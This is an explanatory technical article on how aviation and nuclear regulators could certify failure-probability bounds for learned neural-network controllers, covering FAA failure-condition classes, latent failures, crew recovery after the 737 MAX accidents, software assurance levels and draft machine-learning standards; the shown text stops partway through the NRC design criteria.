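# Certifying probabilistic safety bounds for learned control systems

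## What a safety certificate for a learned controller must show

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of rules an engineer wrote. Many are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs come close to a set of examples or earn a high score in simulation. Before such a controller can steer an aircraft or regulate a reactor, a public authority must certify that its design meets the safety rules.

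Developers of learned controllers usually offer a statistical guarantee that the system will stay within its limits with some probability and, when it leaves them, return within a set time. Aviation and nuclear authorities ask instead for very low failure rates, designs in which no single failure leads to disaster, and recovery that they can rely on. It is not obvious that the statistical guarantee can be converted into evidence that meets these requirements.

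*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives a realistic example of a learned controller. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second it issues one of five commands: carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right, or turn strongly right. The original design looks up each command in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. A proposed replacement uses 45 neural networks that approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes and alert the drone earlier. The replacement lacked a proof that it prevents a collision from every possible starting position.

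Everything that follows concerns controllers whose weights stay fixed in operation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, calls these "learned AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and distinguishes them from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. Assessors can examine a fixed network once, before it flies, but they cannot examine every version of a network that keeps changing. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic.

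### Who applies and who decides

The company that wants to build or modify the aircraft applies, and the authority decides. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes the procedure for large aeroplanes. The applicant works out what can go wrong, classes each outcome by the harm it does, chooses a way of showing that the design complies with the rule, and then seeks a finding from the FAA that it does. The document is an advisory circular, so it describes one acceptable route and binds nobody. An applicant may propose another. (Nuclear regulators divide the work in much the same way: the company that wants to run the plant makes the safety case, and the regulator accepts or refuses it.)

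The freedom to propose another route matters because the usual one does not work for a neural network. Engineers ordinarily derive requirements for each system from those for the whole aircraft, then derive requirements for each piece of software from those for its system, so that an assessor can trace any line of code back to a requirement. The FAA roadmap acknowledges that learning breaks these links, because nobody can trace thousands of weights to a requirement. Training examples are a poor substitute for requirements since, as Clavière and colleagues point out, they specify behaviour only at the listed points. Even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee a network that meets it.

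The authorities have not lowered the safety target to compensate for this. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but considers its current guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, insists in a paper for a September conference of aviation directors that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggests that authorities first ask applicants about the intended function, the operating limits, the human role, the data, the validation evidence and the monitoring after entry into service. EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals, and guidance on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) appeared only in the draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June. An applicant in late 2026 therefore has a fairly clear target but no settled way to prove that a learned controller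 meets it.

The FAA roadmap treats AI as a tool, and the designer is responsible for what the tool does unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

### Random failures and design errors

Nobody can say when a particular relay will wear out and stick, but a large population of relays sticks at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in a calculation. Failures from a design error depend on the inputs. If a programmer writes "greater than" where the logic needs "greater than or equal to", every copy of the program goes wrong whenever the two values are equal, and only then, until somebody corrects the error.

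IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, in definitions that Morgan (2018) reproduces in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Morgan finds this definition incomplete, citing stray photons that corrupt a bit of memory. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that software faults are systematic.

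The FAA circular makes a similar distinction between errors and failures. An *error* is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or a wrong action by crew or maintenance staff. A *failure* is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures, and it reserves its probability figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For errors in complex systems it relies on development assurance, which consists of planned checks during design that give confidence that people found and corrected the mistakes. It does so because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, since nobody can list all its states, or may need too many tests.

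Wrong outputs from a neural network belong mostly with the design errors. With fixed weights and properly working hardware, the same input gives the same output. In the model that Clavière and colleagues use, the aircraft's motion is also deterministic, so each starting position leads to exactly one path, and an encounter that ends in a collision does so on every replay. Real flights never repeat exactly, because wind and sensor noise vary, but that variation is in the network's inputs. Suppose that low sun on a wet runway leads a camera-based network to compute a runway position 15 m too far left. Every aircraft of that type that meets the same light on the same runway will get much the same wrong answer, and two identical networks on one aircraft will get it at the same time.

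Errors in a neural network only partly resemble coding errors. A reviewer can trace a coding error to a particular line, but a network's error may have no such location, and the FAA roadmap warns that the network's anomalous behaviour might not even be identifiable. Checks designed to catch human mistakes are therefore less effective for networks.

None of this makes it meaningless to give a learned controller a failure probability. Let $F$ be the set of situations in which its outputs lead to a failure, and let $D$ be the distribution of situations that the fleet actually meets. Then

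$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}(x \in F).$$

The controller fixes $F$. All the chance is in $D$. This $p$ is a perfectly good number, but it describes the controller and its operating conditions jointly, so a new airport or a harder winter can change it while every weight stays the same. (A relay's failure rate depends on heat and vibration too. Still, two relays do not normally stick in the same second merely because they are the same model.)

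### A failure probability and the confidence in it

A failure probability is how often the system fails, while a confidence level is how often the method used to estimate that probability would give a correct bound if the whole test were repeated. People use "99.9% safe" to mean either one.

Suppose a controller completes 1,000 independent, representative test approaches without a failure. If its true failure probability were one in 1,000 per approach, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the clean record is weak evidence that the controller does better than one in 1,000. If the true probability were three in 1,000, the chance would drop to about 0.05. The tester can therefore report a failure probability below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 1,000 approaches support only a looser bound of about 0.46%. A claim cannot be checked unless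 it states both the bound and the confidence level.

The FAA circular states that component failure data are seldom precise and that the applicant should allow for this conservatively. If critical data or assumptions are hard to validate, the applicant should make the analysis or design more conservative, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. This is easier to do for a relay with decades of service records than for a new neural network, which has none.

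### Per hour and per demand

Aviation safety targets are average probabilities per flight hour, meaning the expected number of occurrences of a failure over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. This unit suits equipment that works continuously. A reactor shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, so the natural measure for it is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed.

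The two cannot be compared until somebody supplies a demand rate. While demands are rare, or failures on demand are unlikely,

$$\text{failures per hour} \approx \text{demands per hour} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}.$$

A protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year fails about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ times per hour. If it faces one demand an hour, it fails $10^{-4}$ times per hour, nearly nine thousand times as often. In the FAA circular, the reliability of equipment that protects against cargo fires or gusts is likewise assessed together with the probability of the event.

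The designer of a learned controller partly determines the demand rate. If a second system must intervene whenever the controller deviates from its intended behavior, each deviation is a demand on that system, and frequent deviations require it to be far more reliable.

For functions that matter only in one phase of flight, the circular applies the requirement per flight, and the applicant converts it to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight. With one approach per flight, a probability of $q$ per approach therefore counts as $q$ per flight hour. Without this convention, an applicant could make the risk of a controller that flies approaches look ten times smaller on a ten-hour flight by averaging over the cruise, although the controller is dangerous for only a few minutes per flight.

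### An example: flying the approach

Suppose a learned controller keeps an aircraft on a prescribed path as it descends towards a runway.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions | one per second (3,600 an hour) |
| Soft limit | 10 m from the path |
| Hard limit | 40 m from the path |
| Fastest outward drift | 5 m per second |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real aircraft or regulation. A soft limit is a boundary the aircraft may cross briefly. Each period it spends outside is an excursion, and the longest excursion the designer allows is the recovery deadline. A hard limit is a boundary the aircraft must never cross. In this example, crossing a hard limit is assumed to be catastrophic, which in the FAA's classification means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

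The two limits are 30 m apart. At the fastest drift, the aircraft crosses that distance in six seconds, or six controller decisions. A ten-second recovery deadline would therefore not protect against the worst case, because the aircraft could pass the hard limit four seconds before the deadline.

The example also shows that a low error rate can mislead if errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose one decision in a million is wrong, and each wrong decision sends the aircraft outward at full drift for one second. At 3,600 decisions an hour, that is one wrong decision roughly every 278 hours. A single wrong decision moves the aircraft 5 m, which the next decision can start to correct. Starting from the soft limit, the aircraft reaches the hard limit after six wrong decisions in a row. If the six were independent, the probability of such a run would be $(10^{-6})^6 = 10^{-36}$. That figure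 is not credible, because whatever caused the first error, such as glare or a faulty sensor, will very likely still be there a second later, making another error more likely than one in a million.

An authority would need answers to three questions before it could certify this controller. The first is what the standards require, including both a maximum failure rate (for a catastrophic outcome in aviation, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour) and design rules that apply however low the failure rate is. The second is whether those standards can accept a claim with timed recovery, which is roughly that, with a stated probability, the aircraft never goes beyond 40 m and is back within 10 m by the deadline. The third is how much the safety argument depends on components failing independently. A designer who cannot show that the learned controller meets the target alone will add a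 monitor, which decides when to take control away from it, and a backup controller, which then brings the aircraft back. Multiplying the failure probabilities of all three gives a very small number, but this is correct only if their failures are independent.

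## Finding the required failure rate in aviation

An applicant who wants to put a learned controller on a large aeroplane starts from 14 CFR 25.1309, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations. It covers almost every system on the aircraft, whatever the technology. Its current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 and closely follows the European equivalent.

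The well-known target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (described earlier), not from the rule itself. The rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. An applicant must meet that requirement and can use the circular's figures to help show that it has.

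### From harm to hourly rate

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by failures or errors. The applicant classifies each one by the harm it does. Engineers find these conditions through a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft, then those of each system, and work out what would happen if a function were lost, worked incorrectly, or failed together with another. They consider the effects on the aircraft, on the pilots' workload, and on everyone else aboard or nearby. In the first pass, engineers ignore how each function is implemented, so a neural network and a hydraulic valve whose failures have the same effects get the same class and the same target failure rate.

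The FAA pairs each class with a limit in words and a limit in numbers:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | On the order of $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote: not expected on each aircraft, but possibly several times across a number of them | On the order of $10^{-5}$ or less |
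| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: possibly a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | On the order of $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | On the order of $10^{-9}$ or less |

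(Failure conditions with no safety effect have no limit, and applicants need not calculate anything for minor ones.)

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 60,000 hours, illustrates how the verbal probability categories correspond to numerical rates. The fleet flies 60 million hours in total. At $10^{-3}$ per hour, each aircraft experiences the failure condition about 60 times. At $10^{-5}$, it occurs about 600 times across the fleet, so many aircraft never experience it. At $10^{-7}$, the whole fleet has about six occurrences, and at $10^{-9}$ the expected number is 0.06.

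One piece of equipment can produce several failure conditions with very different limits. If the approach controller from the earlier example switches itself off high above the ground and a clear warning sounds, the pilots take over with a little extra work, which might count as minor. If the aircraft drifts past the 10 m soft limit and comes back, it has temporarily lost some of its margin, which an assessor might call major. Drifting past the 40 m hard limit is catastrophic by assumption. A claim about timed excursions therefore needs at least two rates, one for excursions that end in time and one for those that reach the hard limit. Under this classification, the first rate could be ten thousand times higher than the second.

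The class also depends on circumstances. A long diversion or bad weather can make the same failure worse, while a second system that does the same job can make it milder. Two failure conditions that engineers class separately as minor or major may be catastrophic together. If one network both steers the aircraft and draws the runway on the pilots' display, its error affects both the steering and the picture the pilots would use to notice the steering error, so the applicant has to class the two effects together.

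### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In a historical appendix, the FAA traces it to British regulators in the 1960s, who put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking this total directly would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

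$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a combined rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. That is three times what the British regulators wanted, although every condition would pass on its own. The combined rate also depends on where engineers draw the boundaries between failure conditions. If they treated "steers too far left" and "steers too far right" as two conditions, each would be allowed its own $10^{-9}$ per hour.

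The FAA adopted the numbers in 1982 and has kept them since. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft whose designers used them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have been acceptably safe in service. It adds that the numbers are not accident-rate goals. This defence is reasonable for those aircraft, but they had conventional control systems. Their service record gives much less reason to think that the same figure, calculated for a neural network, would result in the same level of safety.

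### How the applicant computes the hourly average

The calculation has four steps. The applicant defines an average flight for the fleet, including its duration $T_F$ and its phases, and then works out the probability $P_k$ that the failure condition occurs on flight $k$. Next comes an average over $N$ flights, which is necessary because a hidden failure can make later flights riskier than earlier ones. Finally the applicant divides by the duration:

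$$P_{\text{per hour}} = \frac{1}{T_F} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_k.$$

For a single component that works at the start of the flight and has a constant failure rate $\lambda_j$ during phase $j$, which lasts $T_j$ hours,

$$P_{\text{flight}} = 1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_j \lambda_j T_j\Big).$$

When failure rates are small, the probability that a component fails during a flight is approximately its failure rate multiplied by the flight time. A valve that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a probability of about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ of failing on a 2.5-hour flight. If disaster requires two such valves to fail on the same flight, and their failures are independent, the probability is about $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ per flight, or $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. For larger systems, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to every combination of component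 failures that could cause it.

The FAA allows some slack because component failure data are imprecise. For a remote condition, a calculated value up to twice the limit can still count as "on the order of" the limit. For extremely remote and extremely improbable conditions the factor is three, so an applicant could pass with $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic condition. The FAA may accept a larger factor in individual cases. This slack is enough to cover uncertainty about a valve's failure rate, but it helps little with a network whose failure probability might be $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-7}$.

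### Why meeting the number is not enough

The FAA treats a calculated probability below the limit as partial evidence of compliance. It also expects engineering judgement, and it expects the applicant to justify the data, assumptions and method. If relevant experience shows that a catastrophic failure condition can happen, the condition does not count as extremely improbable, even if its calculated probability is below $10^{-9}$.

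For simple, conventional equipment, the applicant can sometimes skip the calculation and rely on redundancy and a good service record. For a complex system, the applicant can skip it only by proving close similarity to a design that already complies. The first learned controller of its kind would qualify for neither exception, so it would need the full analysis, and its failure rate would be the hardest input to justify.

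The formula above assumes that each component has a mature failure rate, preferably from service history. A network with fixed weights has no such rate, because its failure probability depends on how often the fleet meets situations that the network handles badly, such as the earlier example of low sun on a wet runway. An applicant might therefore try to estimate how often those situations occur and enter that figure in the fault tree.

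The FAA restricts when an applicant can take credit for a condition being rare. For conditions that the aircraft is meant to handle, such as flying in cloud, the applicant should usually assume a probability of 1. The circular lists accepted probabilities for some other conditions, such as one flight in 100 for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing. Low sun on a wet runway is not on the list, so an applicant who wanted credit for its rarity would need statistically valid data and early agreement from the FAA.

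Engineers may multiply the probability of a weather condition by the probability of a system failure only if the two are independent or the calculation accounts for their dependence. Here the glare causes the error, so the two are strongly dependent. If one landing in 2,000 occurs in this glare and the network always misplaces the runway when it does, the failure probability is at least one in 2,000 per landing, however well the network performs in ordinary light.

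### No single failure may be catastrophic

Besides meeting the hourly limit, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose that losing one power supply would bring the aircraft down, and that the manufacturer could prove that the power supply fails only once in $10^{12}$ hours. The failure rate would be a thousand times lower than the limit, but the design would still break the rule. Designers must assume that any single element fails on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the aircraft survives.

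The principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe predates the numerical limits. The Concorde standard set no numerical limit for an individual catastrophic condition, because no foreseeable single failure was allowed to cause one. The 2024 amendment added this prohibition to section 25.1309. The older wording, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that any failure condition preventing continued safe flight and landing be extremely improbable, and the fail-safe principle came from the FAA's guidance.

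The applicant may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not happen. The FAA does not allow probabilistic methods for that judgement, so the applicant cannot use an hourly failure rate to justify it. A single failure that is catastrophic only in certain weather is still normally unacceptable, unless the probability of that weather is extremely remote or the aircraft would have to be outside its normal flight envelope. Failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as one failure.

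The computer running a learned controller can lose power or overheat, so the aircraft must survive without it. The network's mistakes are harder to classify, because the FAA distinguishes errors from failures, and a wrong output from a working computer is the result of an error. An applicant could therefore argue that the single-failure rule does not cover wrong outputs, and that development assurance addresses them as it does for ordinary software. This argument works only if the applicant can provide that assurance. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the network could give a wrong output on any flight, and to add a safeguard that keeps the result from being catastrophic.

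### Failures that stay hidden

A latent failure is one that is neither detected nor announced when it occurs, so a backup may already be broken when it is needed. The FAA cites weak controls on such failures as one cause of past accidents and incidents. Before 2024, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic.

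Applicants must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum. Further conditions apply when two failures are enough for catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- The applicant must show that it is impractical to make the design tolerate another failure.
- Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe must together be remote, or on the order of $10^{-5}$ per hour.
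- The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If several hidden failures could combine with the same second failure, the limit applies to their sum.

The combination must still be extremely improbable as well. If a latent failure occurs at rate $\lambda_L$ and mechanics check for it every $T$ hours, the chance that it is present reaches about $\lambda_L T$ by the end of the interval. Multiplying by the rate $\lambda_A$ of the second failure gives the catastrophic rate. In the FAA's simplest example,

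$$\lambda_L T \times \lambda_A = \frac{1}{1000} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour.}$$

If the second failure were ten times as frequent, at $10^{-5}$ per hour, the probability that the hidden failure is present could be at most 1 in 10,000.

The separate limits can rule out a design whose product is well below $10^{-9}$. The rates below come from a larger worked example in the circular:

| Hidden failure | Chance that it is present | Rate of second failure | Product per hour | Outcome |
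| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, checked every 1,000 hours | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-7}$ per hour | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | Fails: the hidden failure is present too often |
| $10^{-6}$ per hour, checked every 10 hours | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour (two possible failures added together) | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | Fails: the second failure is too frequent |
| $10^{-7}$ per hour, checked every 10 hours | $10^{-6}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour | $6.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | Passes |

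In the first row, just before a check, the aircraft has a 1 in 250 chance of being one failure away from disaster. This risk is not apparent from the product of the two failure probabilities because the second failure is so rare.

A monitor that watches a learned controller can fail in this way. It does nothing visible while the controller works correctly, so nobody notices when it stops working. If it fails silently once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to test it at least every 100 hours to keep the chance that it has failed at 1 in 1,000. The controller could then need the monitor to intervene at most once in a million hours. If mechanics tested the monitor before every flight, the two-failure limits would no longer apply, because the monitor could not stay broken for more than one flight. But a controller that needed intervention once in 1,000 hours would still be too unreliable,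 because on a 2.5-hour flight the catastrophic rate would be about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, 25 times the limit.

These calculations cover monitors that break. If a monitor's design leaves it unable to recognise an error caused by glare, that gap is present on every flight, and a maintenance check will not reveal it because the monitor is working as designed.

### Recovery by the crew

The rules allow a design to depend on recovery after a failure. Section 25.1309(c) requires the aircraft to give pilots information about unsafe conditions in time for them to correct the problem. If the applicant's safety case depends on pilots acting, the FAA expects the applicant to verify that the system produces the alert in all relevant conditions, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action correctly and in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists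 help judge this, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength.

The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error, so it does not ask for a probability that the pilots succeed. If the alert is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew responds as required. If the crew cannot perform the task satisfactorily, the applicant has to change the task or the system. An applicant therefore cannot enter "pilot recovers, probability 0.99" in a fault tree, but a claim of recovery within a given time, with a stated probability, can include an automatic backup, because the backup is equipment with failure rates.

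An urgent warning must get the crew's attention while they and the aircraft can still prevent a catastrophe. If an unnoticed failure would be catastrophic, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable. Loss of the warning is classified as a major failure condition by default, and the applicant must also assess false alarms.

In the approach example, an aircraft drifting at the fastest rate would reach the hard limit six seconds after the alert at the soft limit. In those six seconds, the pilots would have to notice the alert, understand it, take control and stop the drift. An applicant who could not show that ordinary crews can do this would have to provide an earlier alert or automatic recovery.

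The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on this judgement. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both crews lost control, and all 346 people aboard died.

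In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other effects of that reading, such as a shaking control column and alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The accident crews faced these effects and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

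A month later, Indonesia's investigators published their report on the Lion Air crash. They found that the assumptions had followed industry guidance but were wrong, and that these assumptions, together with an incomplete review of the multiple effects in the cockpit, had made it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor. The prohibition on single failures applies only to conditions classified as catastrophic, so once Boeing had decided that pilots would cope, the rule allowed a single sensor. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond late or not at all, the same fault would have been classified as catastrophic and the design would have needed a second source of information.

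The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Crew recovery from this failure was therefore possible but unreliable, and an analysis that assumes pilots either cope or don't cannot represent that. The FAA now tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. It revised the circular partly because Congress, in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, had told it to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

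### Why software gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate

The hourly calculation does not include a separate failure rate for ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, each piece of software gets a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The level determines how much checking the developer must do. Level A has 71 objectives, level C has 62 and level D has 26. The levels do not imply failure rates, and engineers may not convert them into rates for the safety assessment.

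ARP4754B, the companion guidance for whole aircraft and systems, covers the stage before software development, when engineers decide what each system must do and check that those requirements are right. According to SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026), it also emphasises testing for unintended behaviour when engineers put the systems together. In June, SAE issued an *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) with further recommendations on applying the guidance.

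In the software process, engineers write high-level requirements for a program and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. Reviewers trace every requirement down to the code and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Testers then run tests based on the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

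At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is below 300 m and the wheels are up. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false, and one with only the wheel condition false.

A trained network can meet some of these objectives easily. The program that runs it is short, a developer can check that it multiplies and adds correctly, and a typical fixed network does the same amount of work on every input, so its running time is predictable. The low-level requirements are the difficulty, because there is no intermediate step between "find the runway" and the weights that a reviewer could check against either. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning, identifies this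 break in traceability as the gap in current certification.

More documentation would not fix this, because developers train networks for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. If engineers could write complete low-level requirements for recognising a runway in fog, they could program the task directly and would have much less need for the network.

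The coverage objective also fails, because a network runs the same few loops of arithmetic for every image. A single photograph may exercise nearly all the code, so a developer can reach almost complete coverage while learning very little about how the network handles other photographs.

The software process requires a traceable design, which developers of learned controllers cannot provide. They can often estimate a failure probability, but the process does not use one.

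### What the authorities now propose for machine learning

The European standards body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are jointly drafting a standard to fill the gap, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds checks on data, training and model performance to the existing process. The draft they presented to the FAA in August 2025 covered only models that are trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and that stop learning before they enter service. Applicants would still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they could not use the standard if that assessment resulted in an assurance level above C.

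That limit excludes any learned component whose role requires level A or B. Designers may be able to work within it, because existing aviation guidance sometimes allows a lower level for one component if an independent component at a higher level prevents the catastrophe. A level C network might qualify if it is paired with a level A monitor, but not if the network could still cause a catastrophe by itself.

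The presentation also left open how the standard would treat a measured error rate. SAE International and EUROCAE described a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also said that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. These descriptions are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. But a runway detector that meets a 99.9% accuracy requirement can still be wrong on one image in 1,000, and someone has to decide how to account for those errors in the safety assessment.

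ED-324's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. That August it released a draft for comment, with replies due by mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). By then SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the joint committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

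EASA is also working on its own rules. *Artificial Intelligence*, an EASA notice, describes a research project on approving machine learning. The project addressed three problems: whether the training data represent real operation, whether good performance carries over to new data, and whether the model and its training withstand disturbances. It also developed a practical version of EASA's "W-shaped" process. Conventional development resembles a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. The W adds a second dip, in which developers train and check the model before they implement it, then check the implemented version again.

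The legal rules are less advanced. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. The June draft that introduced reinforcement learning also covers Level 3 systems, EASA's category for advanced automation.

The FAA's AI roadmap does not give applicants a method of compliance. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says the FAA and EASA are both still developing guidance on adapting existing safety standards to AI.

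The first issue of ED-324 would not cover an approach controller that learned by trial and error, even if EUROCAE published it on time. The standard covers only supervised learning, and a controller whose errors alone could be catastrophic would need a level above C. SAE International and EUROCAE intend to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. Before that, EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps between reinforcement learning and the current draft, due on 30 June 2027. Until a suitable standard exists, the applicant would have to propose its own method and persuade the authority to accept it.

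## Finding the required failure rate in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators impose engineering rules that a plant must meet whatever its calculated risk, and they judge the risk of the whole plant separately. They don't give applicants a table that pairs each kind of harm with an hourly limit. The reliability that any one controller needs follows from the engineering rules and the judgment of plant risk, and it depends heavily on what else protects the reactor.

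In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which does not require eliminating all risk. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), applicants have historically met this standard in part by complying with prescriptive, deterministic rules. Under a deterministic rule, the assessor assumes a failure has happened and checks the outcome, regardless of how likely the failure was. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also combines engineering rules with risk figures, and limits the reliability an applicant may claim for software.

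### How a reactor protection system works

A power reactor has a control system and a protection system. The control system runs the plant from day to day, adjusting pumps, valves and control rods to keep power, pressure and water level near chosen values. The protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. NRC guidance for research reactors also lists the two systems separately.

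In a typical pressurised-water reactor, a shutdown goes like this:

1. Four sensors measure the same quantity, such as coolant pressure. Each has its own electronics, and a sensor with its electronics forms a channel.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a fixed set point. Designers put the set point well short of the value that would damage fuel, to allow for sensor error and for the time a shutdown takes.
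3. If at least two of the four channels are past the set point, the voting logic orders a trip, or rapid shutdown (also called a scram).
4. Circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnetic drives that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop in within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction.
5. Cooling systems carry away the remaining heat. Radioactive decay still produces about 6% of full power just after the trip and more than 1% an hour later, so the reactor is safe only while cooling continues.

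With two-out-of-four voting, one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each fails with probability $q$ and they fail independently,

$$P_{\text{no trip}} = 4q^3(1-q) + q^4 \approx 4q^3.$$

For $q = 10^{-3}$ this gives $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per demand. No regulator would accept that figure, because the same calibration mistake on all four channels would make the vote fail.

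IEEE 603, the main American standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, and allows only a deliberate act by the operators to return the plant to normal operation. Recovery here means shutting the reactor down and leaving it in that state, whereas in the approach example the controller returns the aircraft to its path and continues flying. Because a reactor can stop in this way and an aircraft 100 m above the ground cannot, a nuclear regulator can tolerate a control system that occasionally behaves incorrectly, as long as the shutdown works.

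### The US design criteria

The NRC's general design criteria are in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, keeps up to date. They define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions. If one occurrence disables several components, it still counts as one failure. The criteria that bear most directly on a learned controller are these:

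| Criterion | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | The protection system acts automatically to keep fuel within its design limits during expected disturbances, and detects accidents |
| 21 | No single failure disables the protection function, and operators can test channels while the reactor runs |
| 22 | Designers use diversity, such as different operating principles, as far as practical |
| 23 | The protection system fails into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or meets extreme conditions |
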